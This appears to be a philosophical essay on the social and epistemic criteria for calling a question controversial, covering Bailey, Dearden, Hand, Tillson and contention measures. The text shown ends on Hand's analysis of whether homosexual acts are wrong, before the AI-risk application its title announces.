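# When Expert Disagreement Makes a Question Controversial: Criteria for Open and Settled Questions, Applied to Catastrophic Risk from AI

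## What is being asked when a question is called controversial

In ordinary speech, a controversial question is one that people argue about. People use the word for matters as different as abortion, vaccine safety and the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. For more than forty years, philosophers have asked whether disagreement alone makes a question controversial, or whether the evidence must also leave room for more than one answer.

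The debate began in the philosophy of education because teachers have to decide which questions to teach along with an answer and which to leave to the class. Robert Dearden, a British philosopher of education, proposed a test for telling them apart in a 1981 article. Michael Hand defended the test in 2007 and 2008, and in *Revisited* (2026) he surveys the objections it has drawn since. Dearden and Hand hold the epistemic criterion, under which a question is controversial only if people can hold contrary answers to it without being contrary to reason. They reject what they call the behavioural criterion, under which a question is controversial if enough people disagree about it. Another name for this is the social criterion, because it depends only on the state of opinion in a society, but Anders and Shudak, in *Criteria for Controversy* (2016), use that name for a different test, whether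 an issue matters in students' lives in and out of school.

### A report and a judgement

Suppose a health minister tells a reporter that the link between vaccines and autism is controversial. She may mean that some parents believe in the link and others do not, which is true and could be checked with a poll. Or she may mean that researchers have yet to find out whether there is a link, so nobody should state an answer as fact. This second claim is false. Because she could use the same sentence for either claim, a listener can easily conclude that the science is unfinished when she meant only that parents disagree.

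Someone who calls a question "controversial" is sometimes reporting that people disagree about it, and sometimes judging that everyone concerned should treat it as unresolved. The report needs a headcount to support it, whereas supporting the judgement requires looking at the evidence.

According to Anders and Shudak, Dearden pointed out that children will argue over capital cities and spelling, where well-established answers exist, and he denied that such quarrels are controversies. Hand objected that the capital of Australia is controversial among the children arguing about it, in a perfectly good sense of the word, and that Dearden had confused how people use the word with what a teacher ought to treat as unresolved. Hand seems right. Showing that a way of speaking would make for bad lessons doesn't refute it, so the case for treating a question as unresolved has to rest on something other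 than how people use the word "controversial".

A report that people disagree may reflect more than the difference between their beliefs. Researchers usually measure disagreement by whether one person accepts a claim that another rejects, or by the difference between the probabilities they give it. If Alex puts the probability that climate change is real at 0.7 and Sam puts it at 0.3, they disagree by 0.4. In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo tested whether people's own sense of disagreement works this way. They asked 238 adults in the United States for their beliefs on issues in science, religion, politics or morality, then had them rate how much they disagreed with twelve invented characters. The gap between beliefs predicted the ratings, but so did other factors, including how extreme a belief was. Someone's impression that a question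 is controversial may therefore depend partly on how strongly she holds her own view. To find out whether people disagree, it is safer to ask them for their answers than to ask them whether there is a dispute.

### What follows from the judgement

Little follows from a bare report of disagreement. If a question really is unresolved, though, several kinds of people should handle it differently.

Philosophers have worked out the consequences of calling a question controversial in most detail for teachers. Directive teaching aims to persuade students that a claim is true or false, while non-directive teaching aims not to persuade them. *What is a controversial issue?* (2012) gives the usual rule of teaching settled issues directively and controversial ones non-directively, and adds that teachers are professionally accountable for the choice. Hand describes non-directive teaching in *Should we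 teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?* (2007) as presenting the rival positions as even-handedly as possible. According to Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a teaching guide to Hand's article, the reasoning behind the rule is that educators who know what is right have a duty to encourage students towards it, while educators who are not certain have no answer to commend.

The rule is milder than it may sound. Hand lets a directive teacher persuade only by rational means. *When to teach for belief* (Tillson, 2017) lists these as presenting evidence with sound arguments and appealing to people the students regard as authorities. A non-directive teacher may tell the class what she thinks, as long as she does not try to persuade them. Tillson worries that two teachers could then behave identically and differ only in their intentions, so he looks for an observable difference. One candidate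 is marking, since a teacher can mark "2 + 2 = 5" wrong but not "blue is nicer than pink".

A journalist faces much the same choice, with less space. If a question is unresolved, a fair article presents the main answers and the reasons for each without endorsing one. If it is resolved, the journalist can still cover the dispute, which may be news, but should tell readers which side the evidence supports.

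Officials are in a harder position than teachers. They often cannot hold back, because doing nothing is also a decision. When a question is unresolved, an official can prefer measures that would have tolerable results under more than one answer, set a review date, and pay for research that might settle the question. Once it is settled, hedging against the other answers mostly wastes money.

A doctor, lawyer or other adviser should answer a client's question if it has an answer. If it doesn't, she should say so, explain what would follow from each possibility, and make clear that her own view is an opinion. Some philosophers would restrict her further. Carter (2018), in *On behalf of controversial view agnosticism*, discusses the thesis that reason obliges people to withhold judgement on much of what they believe about religion, morality, politics and other controversial subjects. Critics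 have called the thesis spineless, and an adviser who followed it strictly would often have no opinion to give.

Teaching a settled question as open, or an open question as settled, harms pupils. Those who learn that vaccines may or may not cause autism miss knowledge that bears on their health, and teaching one interpretation of quantum mechanics as fact leads pupils to think they know something that nobody has established.

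### Disputed, open and settled

A question is *disputed* when people in some population disagree about the answer, whatever their reasons, as with whether astronauts landed on the Moon. A question is *open* when the available evidence and argument leave more than one reasonable answer, as with whether Mars ever had life. It is *settled* when they leave only one, as with whether smoking causes lung cancer. A settled question may still be disputed.

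Whether a question is controversial depends on which population is disputing it. The philosopher Emily Robertson, whose 2016 book with Jonathan Zimmerman is the subject of U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The Epistemic Criterion*, distinguishes disputes between experts and a significant part of the public from disputes solely among experts. The public can dispute a question furiously when the relevant university departments don't dispute it at all, and the reverse can also happen.

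Whether a question is open depends on the evidence available at the time, so new evidence can settle an open question or reopen a settled one. A question can be settled without mathematical proof. The evidence leaves no reasonable way to deny that smoking causes lung cancer, even though nobody can deduce this from axioms.

Robertson defines the terms slightly differently. She counts a question as open when no answer satisfies most informed people and informed people would grant that each contending position has good reasons behind it; it is settled once most informed people are satisfied with one answer. Her definitions and the evidence-based ones will usually classify questions the same way, since informed people tend to notice what the evidence supports. But if "open" meant only "disputed among informed people", it would make no sense to ask whether those people had misjudged the evidence,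 and that is sometimes worth asking.

### Experts, peers and two kinds of evidence

An *expert* is someone whose knowledge and skill make them markedly more reliable than a layperson on the question at hand. An epidemiologist is an expert on whether a vaccine raises the rate of a disease, but this doesn't make them an expert on whether schools should exclude unvaccinated children. A professorship or a large audience is at best a sign of expertise. Tillson similarly describes an intellectual authority as a person in a position to give reliable opinions on a topic. He distinguishes this from *perceived* authority, because a cult's followers may credit its leader with knowledge he lacks.

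*Epistemic peers* are people who are about equally well informed on a question and about equally good at judging it, such as two radiologists with the same training who look at the same scan.

The scan is *first-order evidence* about whether the patient has a tumour. Such evidence, which can include data, experiments and arguments, bears directly on the question. Suppose one radiologist learns that her colleague read the scan differently, or that she made a string of errors at the end of her last night shift. She now has *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well people have judged the first-order evidence. The scan has not changed, but she may have reason to be less sure of her reading.

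### Four combinations

Whether people dispute a question is one matter and whether the evidence leaves it open is another, so there are four combinations.

| | Open | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| **Disputed** | Which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct? | Do vaccines cause autism? |
| **Little disputed or undisputed** | Does P equal NP? | Is water H2O? |

Physicists use the same quantum theory to predict the results of experiments extremely accurately, but for about a century they have given conflicting accounts of what the theory describes. In some accounts, a measurement makes a physical state collapse into one outcome; in others, every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of the world; and in still others, particles have definite positions all along. These accounts agree on the results of every experiment performed so far, so those results cannot show which account is correct.

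Studies covering hundreds of thousands of children have found no higher rate of autism among vaccinated children than among unvaccinated ones, but some parents and politicians still believe there is a link. An electric current splits water into two volumes of hydrogen for every one of oxygen, which supports the formula H₂O, and almost no one disputes that formula.

That leaves P versus NP, a problem in the theory of computing. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. The question is whether the two classes are the same. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) puts this less formally as whether everything efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable.

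The entry for P versus NP in the table needs a date, because mathematics moved quickly in late 2026. On 23 November, *Le « boss final » des mathématiques* (Imperatrice, 2026) described the question as still open after more than fifty years. The same day, two AI companies, Anthropic and then OpenAI, released proofs of an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P and NP differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that researchers have regarded this analogue as a warm-up for the real problem since the late 1970s, and he still calls the statement that P and NP differ a conjecture. On 28 November, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of results too dangerous to publish, but a rumoured proof does not settle the question for people who cannot read it. On 4 December, the Clay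 Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, discussed claimed proofs for two of its other prize problems in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) and mentioned none for P versus NP. As far as the public record shows, the problem was still unsolved in early December 2026.

One of those two other problems, the Riemann hypothesis, is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the institute's update, a formally verified proof was announced on 20 November. If the proof stands, the question has gone from open to settled, and the mathematicians who already believed the hypothesis did not have to change their answer.

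Hand thinks cases like those in the vaccine and P versus NP cells are common. In a passage that Anders and Shudak quote, he observes that many disputes concern questions with entirely satisfactory answers, and that many questions with several possible answers are "too remote from people's practical or theoretical concerns" to start much of a dispute. Remoteness only partly explains why there is little dispute over P versus NP. Computer scientists care about it a great deal, but most of them expect the same answer.

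### Rows or columns

Two people can agree on where all four questions belong in the table and still disagree about which are controversial. If the rows define the word, the questions about quantum mechanics and vaccines are controversial. If the columns define it, the questions about quantum mechanics and P versus NP are controversial, and the vaccine question is not, even if many people protest about it.

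An argument over whether a question is controversial may be only an argument about a word. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) gives an intuitive account on which a dispute is verbal when the parties agree on the relevant facts and differ only over the language for describing them. Chalmers takes an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and bystanders argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. Once James distinguished two meanings of "go round", the bystanders had nothing left to argue about.

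Part of the argument about "controversial" would end in the same way if people used "disputed" for the rows and "open" for the columns. But the teacher would still have to decide whether to handle the vaccine question like the one about quantum mechanics or like the one about water. The rows and columns are also less separate than they look in the table, because disagreement among experts both puts a question in the top row and is higher-order evidence about which column it belongs in. Should "controversial" be defined by the rows or by the columns?

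## The view that disagreement alone is enough

In a 1975 chapter on neutrality in teaching, Charles Bailey, a British philosopher of education, treated a question as controversial when numbers of people disagree about it. The Humanities Project, a British curriculum scheme of the time, had reserved the word for disputes that depend on value judgements, but Bailey's definition allows controversies about science and history as well as about art, religion and politics. Bailey called the deciding factor the "social fact" of dispute, a phrase quoted in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (Bertucio, 2016).

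Under the strongest form of the social criterion, a question is controversial within a group if and only if a substantial number of its members disagree about the answer. It doesn't matter whether they have good reasons, bad reasons or none, or whether someone has already proved one of the answers.

This view is appealing partly because anyone can check whether people disagree. An editor who knows no physics can find out whether nuclear power is controversial in France by commissioning a poll, and an editor with the opposite politics would get the same result.

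Bailey's criterion also spares teachers and editors from ruling on the truth. A teacher who has to decide which answers are reasonable will sometimes be wrong, and the people she rules against may suspect her motives. Bertucio cites a study of American high-school teachers by Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, in which several teachers said that schools should teach the validity of same-sex marriage as a closed question and compared opposition to it with racism. Bertucio generally finds the case for the epistemic criterion convincing, but he says that opponents of same-sex marriage see declaring the question closed as just another tactic in the dispute. Under Bailey's criterion, the teacher only has to observe that people disagree and teach the disagreement.

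### Measuring disagreement

The computer scientists Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017) give the most exact version of the criterion. In *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, they define *contention* as the chance that two people drawn at random from a population hold conflicting stances on a topic.

To calculate it, call the population Ω and the topic T, and sort the people into groups G₁, G₂ and so on, one for each stance. Anyone with no stance goes into a separate group, G₀. If each person holds at most one stance, and every stance conflicts with every other, then

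P(c | Ω, T) = Σ 2 |Gᵢ| |Gⱼ| / |Ω|²

where |Gᵢ| is the number of people in group i, |Ω| is the number in the whole population, and the sum takes each pair of different stances once, leaving out G₀.

Suppose 100 people split 80–20 on a question. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to draw one person and then another, if the same person can be drawn twice. In 80 × 20 = 1,600 of these, the first person is in the majority and the second is in the minority, and in another 1,600 the order is reversed. The chance that the two disagree is therefore 3,200 in 10,000, or 0.32.

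With k stances, the highest possible value is (k − 1)/k, which occurs when everyone has a stance and the groups are equal in size. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues divide by this maximum so that scores always run from 0 to 1. For two stances the maximum is 0.5, so this doubles the raw value.

| Split, with no abstainers | Conflicting draws out of 10,000 | Raw chance | Contention score |
|---|---|---|---|
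| 50–50 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 80–20 | 3,200 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 97–3 | 582 | 0.058 | 0.12 |

People who take no stance lower the contention score because they disagree with nobody. For the 2016 US presidential election, contention between supporters of the two main candidates was 0.89 among those who voted. It fell to 0.31 when Dori-Hacohen and colleagues included the estimated 41.1% of eligible voters who did not vote.

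To answer the question in their title, they used two 2014 Pew Research Center surveys, one of about 2,000 American adults and one of about 3,700 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Contention over climate change was low among the scientists and high among the public. On some topics, including fracking and offshore drilling, the scientists were about as divided as the public. The gap in contention was widest for evolution. Ninety-eight per cent of the scientists said that living things have evolved over time, which puts their contention score at 0.08 or less. Thirty-one per cent of the public said that living things have existed in their present form since the beginning, and if all the others accepted evolution, the public's score would be 0.86.

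Dori-Hacohen and colleagues say that whether climate change is controversial depends on the population being observed. On this view, scientists who insist that there is no controversy and people who see one are both right, because they are describing different populations.

### Four objections

Dearden thought the criterion absurdly generous. If people need only assert a contrary opinion, however ungrounded or self-interested, then "even the shape of the Earth becomes at once controversial" (quoted in Anders and Shudak). Hand, according to *Reading Task*, complains that the criterion "lets in too much". Petrovic (2016), in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, notes that a small number of people deny that the Holocaust happened, which would make it controversial by this criterion. Bertucio describes a Californian school that in 2014 asked eighth-graders to examine whether the Holocaust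 had occurred or had been invented for political and financial gain. He says Bailey's standard would permit the assignment because Holocaust deniers exist. Bezalel, in *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, argues from case studies that the criterion fails in principle as a guide to teaching about conspiracy theories.

The obvious reply is to set a threshold. So few people believe the Earth is flat that the contention score for that question would be close to zero in most countries. A rule that ignored scores below, say, 0.2 would exclude it, along with Holocaust denial.

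But a threshold removes only unpopular errors. In the early 1970s, fewer than 20% of Americans wanted to legalise marijuana, so the contention score was below 0.64, although reasonable people could surely differ on the question. Any threshold low enough to include it would probably also include whether living things evolved, since 31% of American adults in 2014 thought they had not. No cut-off can separate the two cases properly, because the score measures how many people hold a view, not whether they have any grounds for it.

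A second complaint is that the criterion leaves out open questions that nobody disputes. If a population has only one stance on a topic, or none, contention is zero by definition. Suppose no one has studied the effects of a new food additive over thirty years. Nobody disputes its long-term safety, because no one has thought to ask about it. An official who treated the additive as safe because its contention score was zero would be making a serious mistake.

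Bailey can reasonably reply that people would ordinarily call the additive's safety unknown rather than controversial. Even Anders and Shudak, who think that dispute alone is not enough, hold that a question must actually be disputed to be controversial. But the example shows that an official who needs to know which questions are unresolved can't rely on a list of those that are controversial in Bailey's sense.

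The criterion also needs a minimum number of dissenters and a defined group in which to count them. Petrovic calls it a criterion of "numerosity" and asks how many people must disagree. A threshold of 0.5 on the contention scale would require a minority of about 15%, and a threshold of 0.1 less than 3%. The 97–3 split in the table would count as a controversy under the lower threshold but not the higher one, and the measure provides no basis for choosing between them.

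This objection is weak on its own. The word "tall" is useful even though nobody can say exactly how many centimetres make a man tall. The objection becomes stronger when something important depends on exactly where the line is, as it would if a school had to stop telling pupils that a claim was true once dissent passed 15%. Someone would then have to justify choosing 15%, and couldn't do so from the poll results.

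Dori-Hacohen and colleagues do not offer a threshold, partly because they doubt that contention alone makes something controversial. In 2015, a photograph of a black and blue dress spread around the world because some people saw it as white and gold. The responses to an online poll about it gave a contention score of 0.88, almost the same as the score for the presidential election. They conclude that controversy must have at least one more dimension, and they suggest importance. This seems right as an account of how people use the word, but it doesn't help with the cases that worried Dearden, since people who reject evolution often think the question is very important.

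The choice of population can matter even more than the threshold. In Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, voters split almost evenly, which gave a contention score of 1.00. In Gibraltar, where 95.9% voted to remain, the score was 0.16. Defenders of the social criterion can specify the population and say that leaving was controversial in the United Kingdom and hardly controversial in Gibraltar. Both statements are true and easy to verify, but a teacher in Gibraltar would still have to decide which should shape her lesson. She could also consider her class, her pupils' parents, the town, economists, or the citizens of the European Union. Measuring disagreement within each population wouldn't give her a reason to choose one of them.

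The last objection is that people with money or power can change whether a question counts as controversial. Part of Dearden's complaint is about people whose opinions merely express a vested interest. Suppose an industry spends heavily on advertisements, as tobacco companies did, and opinion on whether its product is harmful moves from 97–3 to 80–20. The contention score rises from 0.12 to 0.64 although nobody has discovered anything. A government could make a question count as uncontroversial by jailing or deporting dissenters until those who remained agreed.

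Some of this is less damaging than it looks, because contention counts the stances people hold. Ten paid spokesmen who appear on television every night add at most ten people to one side, and none if they don't believe what they say. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats everyone equally although some people have far more influence. That limits its use for predicting how a dispute will spread, but it also means that a few very vocal people barely change the score. Their estimate of contention on Twitter is easier to distort, because they counted tweets with hashtags for each side, and a few busy accounts can post many tweets. Counting people properly doesn't help either once a campaign has persuaded them. By then the public really is divided, and the social criterion gives the staged dispute the same status as one that arose from conflicting experiments.

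### The defence that it only describes

One reply covers all four objections. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues note that asking whether climate change *is* controversial differs from asking whether it *should be*, and they claim to answer only the first, descriptive question. On this reading, nothing is wrong with saying that the shape of the Earth is slightly controversial or that a tobacco company has made a question controversial.

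The defence works, and Hand had already conceded this about the children who argue over the capital of Australia. A definition that only counts people may be the most useful one for a sociologist, or for a politician wondering how voters will react to a speech. The same goes for Leibniz's very similar definition, that a controversy is a question over which people hold contrary opinions, although the philosopher Marcelo Dascal has called it "clearly insufficient".

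But under this defence, the criterion no longer settles how to teach a question, which is what made it interesting to teachers. For that, Bailey needs a further principle, such as that teachers should be neutral wherever people disagree, and the objections apply in full to that principle. Hand adds, in a passage Bertucio quotes, that a teacher who was neutral on every disputed matter would convey that "consensus, rather than evidence or argument, is the proper warrant for belief". An editor who gave both sides equal space whenever a poll found disagreement would give readers much the same impression.

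One can defend the principle on democratic grounds by arguing that a public school has no business taking sides among the citizens who pay for it. But that argument depends on a view about the authority of schools, not just on the fact that people disagree.

### Counting only the experts

If most of the trouble comes from counting people who know nothing about the subject, an obvious remedy is to leave them out. Anders and Shudak propose a test of this kind for teachers, which they call the theoretic criterion. Under this criterion, an issue is suitably controversial if, and only if, it is prevalent in the students' social lives and experts on it actually disagree. Without the condition about students' lives, which concerns the choice of lessons, this is the social criterion applied only to experts. The formula for contention still works if Ω contains only experts.

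This version handles the standard counterexamples well, because geographers do not dispute the shape of the Earth and historians do not dispute that the Holocaust happened. An advertising campaign that could persuade a fifth of the public would be less likely to persuade a fifth of epidemiologists. The editor who knows no physics can still apply this version by asking physicists whether they agree.

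Anders and Shudak support their criterion with the Copernican revolution, the acceptance of plate tectonics and the movement to abolish slavery. In each case, they say, a small group disputed a question to which the public already thought it had the answer, so dispute among experts should take priority even over public knowledge. But in two of these cases it is unclear who the experts were. Alfred Wegener, who began arguing for continental drift in 1912, was a meteorologist, so a poll of geologists would have missed him. It is even less clear who the experts on slavery were. A survey of eminent clergymen and jurists in 1780 would have left out most abolitionists and every enslaved person. Anyone who thinks the abolitionists should have counted as experts must believe that they understood the question better than the clergymen and jurists did, which is a judgement about the quality of their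 reasons.

Less dramatic cases involve the same judgement, though it is harder to notice. The scientists in Pew's survey belonged to an association that takes members from every branch of science, so many of those asked about climate change had never studied the climate. If they count, there seems to be no reason to leave out engineers. Counting only climatologists, because they specialise in the subject, would seem to let astrologers decide whether the planets affect people's characters. Astrologers have their own training, journals and professional bodies, and most of them presumably agree that the planets do. They should be excluded because their methods do not produce reliable answers, and Tillson requires an intellectual authority to be reliable.

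The objection about staged disputes also applies to picking experts by a purely social test, such as who holds a university post, because whoever controls appointments can then decide which questions are controversial. In 1948, the Soviet agricultural academy endorsed Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity, and geneticists who rejected it lost their jobs. A count of the remaining post-holders would have shown near-unanimity in favour of a false theory.

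Anders and Shudak see that they need a way to tell which experts to trust. They doubt that anyone can be free of bias, because people always identify authorities from some perspective, so they propose looking for experts who don't reason ad hoc. An expert reasons ad hoc by adding assumptions only to reach a desired conclusion, when those assumptions have no coherent connection to the rest of the expert's worldview. This criterion is no longer purely social, because it tests how well someone reasons. It may also be too weak, since a creationist with a consistent theology could pass it, which would make evolution controversial among experts after all.

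In *Academic Freedom, No-Platforming, and Appeals to "Disciplinary Competence"*, Sokal (2026) reaches a similar point from a dispute about which speakers universities may exclude. He argues that epistemic criteria must come before sociological ones in deciding whether a once-controversial issue is settled and whether a field is a genuine discipline. He worries partly that people can use appeals to "settled science" to disguise the suppression of views they dislike. Counting opinions within a discipline does not prevent this if the people who dislike the views also decide who belongs to the discipline.

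A defender of the experts-only version can still fairly say that judging people is easier than judging the question. A teacher may have excellent reasons to think epidemiologists are reliable, such as their record of tracing outbreaks, even if she cannot assess a vaccine study. She can then find out whether they disagree without evaluating the studies. But she has used evidence of reliability to decide whose disagreement matters, and Bailey's criterion was supposed to make that unnecessary. If she may discount astrologers because their methods are unreliable, it is hard to see why she must count an expert's dissent when the reasons for it are just as bad.

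## The view that contrary answers must be reasonable

Under the definition that Robert Dearden gave in 1981, a question is controversial if "contrary views can be held on it" and none of them goes against reason. Munday reports in *Passionate Utterance and Moral Education* that Hand adopted this definition.

Two views are contrary when they cannot both be true. Both must be reasonable, so a question is not controversial if one of its two answers is foolish. Dearden wrote only that the views "can be held", so nobody has to actually hold either one. P versus NP would count as controversial even if every computer scientist expected the same answer, as long as the evidence did not rule out the other.

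Dearden used "reason" to mean "the body of public knowledge, criteria of truth, critical standards and verification procedures" that people have developed so far, so reason in this sense can change. His example, which Bertucio quotes, is the far side of the Moon. People could once reasonably disagree about what it was like, because it always faces away from the Earth. After a Soviet probe photographed it in October 1959, some of the old opinions became contrary to reason, although the Moon had not changed.

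A view can be reasonable and still be false. Before 1959, a careful astronomer could have been wrong about the far side of the Moon without making any mistake in reasoning.

The standards in Dearden's definition are public, so a belief can be contrary to reason even when the person who holds it is thinking sensibly. The philosopher Neil Levy uses the term "bad beliefs" for beliefs that contradict settled expert opinion, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. He argues that most people who accept them are broadly rational and believe what they have most reason to believe. A mother whose sister, friends and favourite news channel all tell her that vaccines are dangerous may be reasoning well from the evidence she has. The question still isn't controversial in Dearden's sense, because she has seen only a small and unrepresentative part of the public evidence.

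Bertucio worries that if reason depends on the standards of a period, nobody can say that a whole society reasoned badly about morality. Whatever the dominant thinkers of the time accepted would be reasonable, and the majority would decide which questions were open, as under Bailey's criterion. This would follow if public standards were just prevailing opinions, but a society can hold an opinion that its own standards undermine. Some of the men who declared in 1776 that all men are created equal, for example, owned slaves. Bertucio has a better case when the standards themselves are poor, because Dearden would then have to call a question settled when people had not learned to think about it properly.

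### Why Hand wanted a criterion

Hand adopted Dearden's definition to help teachers choose between directive and non-directive teaching. A non-directive teacher doesn't try to persuade her students, but she may still want them to understand a claim and care whether it is true. For instance, she could encourage a class to take an interest in a political theory without encouraging them to believe or disbelieve it.

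A teacher can also steer a class without meaning to. She may nod at one pupil's answer and raise an eyebrow at another's, or say "we believe" when she means "I believe". Tillson calls this "micro-directivity". This is partly why he thinks the rule should cover what teachers do as well as what they intend.

Tillson finds two arguments in Hand's writings, one for teaching settled questions directively and one for not teaching open questions that way. He calls them the Inclusive Argument and the Exclusive Argument.

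He uses the claim that the Earth is 6,000 years old to show why Hand needs both arguments. The Inclusive Argument is enough to rule out a teacher's promoting this claim, because the evidence decisively supports its denial, and she ought to promote that instead. But when the evidence doesn't settle a claim either way, the Inclusive Argument doesn't rule out her picking a side, and the Exclusive Argument is supposed to do so.

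### The Inclusive Argument

This argument comes from Hand's 2008 article. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. The central aim of education is to make students able and inclined to think and act rationally.
2. A rational person lets evidence and argument decide what to believe.
3. If a teacher stays neutral on a question that the evidence has decided, her students will conclude that evidence does not decide what to believe.
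4. Her neutrality therefore works against the central aim of education.
5. So teachers should teach such questions directively.

Warnick and Smith (2014), in *The Controversy Over Controversies*, accept the aim but deny that neutrality has this effect. When a teacher sets a maths problem and keeps the answer to herself, her students conclude that she wants them to find it, not that there is no answer or that reasons are unimportant.

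Hand could reply that the maths teacher is directive in his sense, since she intends her students to reach the right answer and will help them if they don't. Tillson grants this, but he thinks a teacher could also set some problems without ever planning to reveal the answers, and her students would be no less rational for it. He adds, though, that a teacher who lets a student keep a belief contrary to reason has neglected her duty.

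How students interpret a teacher's silence probably depends on the subject. In a maths class, everyone knows that the problem has an answer. But if a class spends a week on even-handed accounts of whether vaccines cause autism, while adults argue about it on television, some students may well conclude that researchers are divided. This is a good reason for the teacher not to be neutral, though it is not quite Hand's reason. These students would be wrong about the state of the evidence, but they might still believe that evidence should decide the question.

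### The Exclusive Argument

Hand gave the other argument in a 2003 article against faith schools. In 2008 he again said that teachers undermine rational thought when they endorse claims for which the evidence is weak or ambiguous. The argument is roughly this:

1. It is wrong to indoctrinate students, which means getting them to hold beliefs on non-rational grounds.
2. If the evidence on a question is not decisive, presenting it will not be enough to convince students of one answer.
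3. A teacher who convinces them anyway must have used non-rational means.
4. She has therefore indoctrinated them, unless they believed her because they took her to be an authority on the question.
5. It is wrong to try to indoctrinate students even if the attempt fails.
6. So teachers should not promote answers to undecided questions.

Hand makes an exception for authority because it can be rational to take the word of someone who seems to know. He doesn't think this helps teachers in faith schools much. He says that pupils, except perhaps in the earliest years, know their teachers cannot vouch for decisive evidence about religion.

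Tillson rejects the third step, because evidence can make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable. Hand himself says the evidence for many religious claims is ambiguous and that reasonable people disagree about what it supports. Suppose a teacher became a Christian through a reasonable interpretation of that evidence. She could explain her interpretation to her students, and some of them might share her belief for the same good reasons.

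She need not hide the rival interpretation to persuade them, though a defender of Hand might say that she must, and that this would be manipulative. Philosophers regularly give a fair account of an opponent's position and then argue for their own, and nobody accuses them of indoctrinating their readers. The Exclusive Argument therefore fails if evidence can make contrary beliefs reasonable.

Tillson still thinks teachers should not do this. He cites I. A. Snook, who wrote a book on indoctrination and distinguished what teachers may say to colleagues from what they may say to students. Colleagues can usually look for the weak points in a one-sided case, unlike most twelve-year-olds. Even a teacher with good grounds for her belief may give her students more confidence in it than the evidence justifies.

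### Momentous propositions

Tillson rejects both of Hand's arguments but defends the criterion on different grounds, and only for propositions he calls *momentous*. He judges whether a proposition is momentous by how much difference it would probably make if someone were wrong about it, undecided about it or unaware of it.

Tillson's main example is that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. He imagines a world in which only doctors know this. A heavy smoker in poor health sees a doctor, who tells him that he has lung cancer and that smoking very probably caused it. The man is astonished, because no one had warned him, and the doctor points out that he had never asked. Tillson thinks the doctors have failed morally, because people who know something momentous should volunteer it. A teacher who left her students to make up their own minds about smoking would fail them in a similar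 way.

This duty would be dangerous if teachers could decide for themselves which momentous claims were true. Tillson therefore requires agreement among the relevant experts before a teacher presents a claim as true. Teachers have seldom tested what they teach, so their authority is usually *inherited* from others. Someone who has read a reliable encyclopaedia can tell people that Everest is higher than K2 without having measured either mountain, but she has no such authority on a question that encyclopaedia writers disagree about.

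Today the claim about smoking easily passes Tillson's test, because ignorance of it can be fatal, no one can reasonably deny it, and the experts agree. A lesson in 1951 would be a harder case. Researchers in Britain and the United States had reported in 1950 that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers, but experts had not yet agreed that smoking was the cause. In 1958 the statistician R. A. Fisher was still suggesting that the same genes might lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer.

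Under Tillson's rule, a teacher in 1951 should not have told her students that smoking causes cancer, although it does and people were dying because they didn't know. This objection to the rule is weaker than it looks, because she could still have described the studies, said that they pointed to smoking, and added that some scientists were not convinced. Students don't need to be certain that cigarettes cause cancer to have a good reason to avoid them. When the stakes are high, a teacher should raise the question early, but she doesn't have to present it as settled.

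High stakes alone can't justify directive teaching, because many claims would be momentous if true. Tillson observes that if Christianity were true, it would matter greatly to children whether they were correctly informed about it. The same goes for the doctrines of rival religions and for most prophecies of disaster. If high stakes were enough, teachers with the most frightening beliefs would have the most freedom to teach them that way.

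Tillson's reason for restricting the criterion to momentous propositions is less clear. Warnick and Smith recommend "soft-directive" teaching, in which a teacher endorses the position she finds most reasonable and encourages students to think about why it might be wrong. Tillson objects that a teacher who took this approach to everything would leave students as confident that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs as that dinosaurs existed. The objection is a good one, but how the dinosaurs died is hardly a momentous question. The objection seems to rest on a more general principle, that students' confidence should match the evidence whatever the stakes.

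Tillson's *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (2023) adopts this principle. He now says that schools should promote *credence*, or degree of confidence, in proportion to the available evidence. In his view, the stakes matter when schools choose what to teach. They should cover a topic, such as whether masks reduce the spread of airborne viruses, if it would be harmful for children not to have the correct view about it.

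This seems better than the restricted rule. It also suits questions where the evidence favours an answer without settling it, since a teacher can say that an asteroid probably killed the dinosaurs.

### Hand's test case

Hand applied the criterion in 2007 to whether homosexual acts are morally wrong. The question was politically sensitive in British schools. Section 28 of the Local Government Act 1988 had prohibited teaching the acceptability of homosexuality in state schools, and Parliament repealed it only in 2003.

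Under Dearden's definition, the question is controversial only if someone can rationally defend an answer on each side. In *'Tell them it's OK to be gay'*, Bloom reports how Hand looked for such a defence.

Hand began with the reasons heterosexuals have sex, which include procreation, pleasure, companionship, sexual release and intimacy. He regarded all of these as good reasons, and all except procreation are available to homosexuals too. Homosexual acts therefore seem as legitimate as heterosexual ones unless there is some objection to them, and Hand considered three.

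The best-known argument that sex between men is wrong comes from the Bible, where Leviticus 18:22 calls it an abomination. Hand replied that this verse shows it to be wrong only if every biblical injunction is morally sound. The Bible also sanctions slavery, subordinates women and prescribes death for people who work on the Sabbath. Someone who rejects these passages accepts that a biblical command can be mistaken, so she needs a further reason to think this one is correct.

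Another objection is that it is wrong to use a part of the body in a way that disregards its biological function. On this view, if the function of the sexual organs is reproduction, all non-reproductive sex is wrong. Hand pointed out that by the same reasoning it would be immoral to walk on one's hands or pick something up with one's toes.
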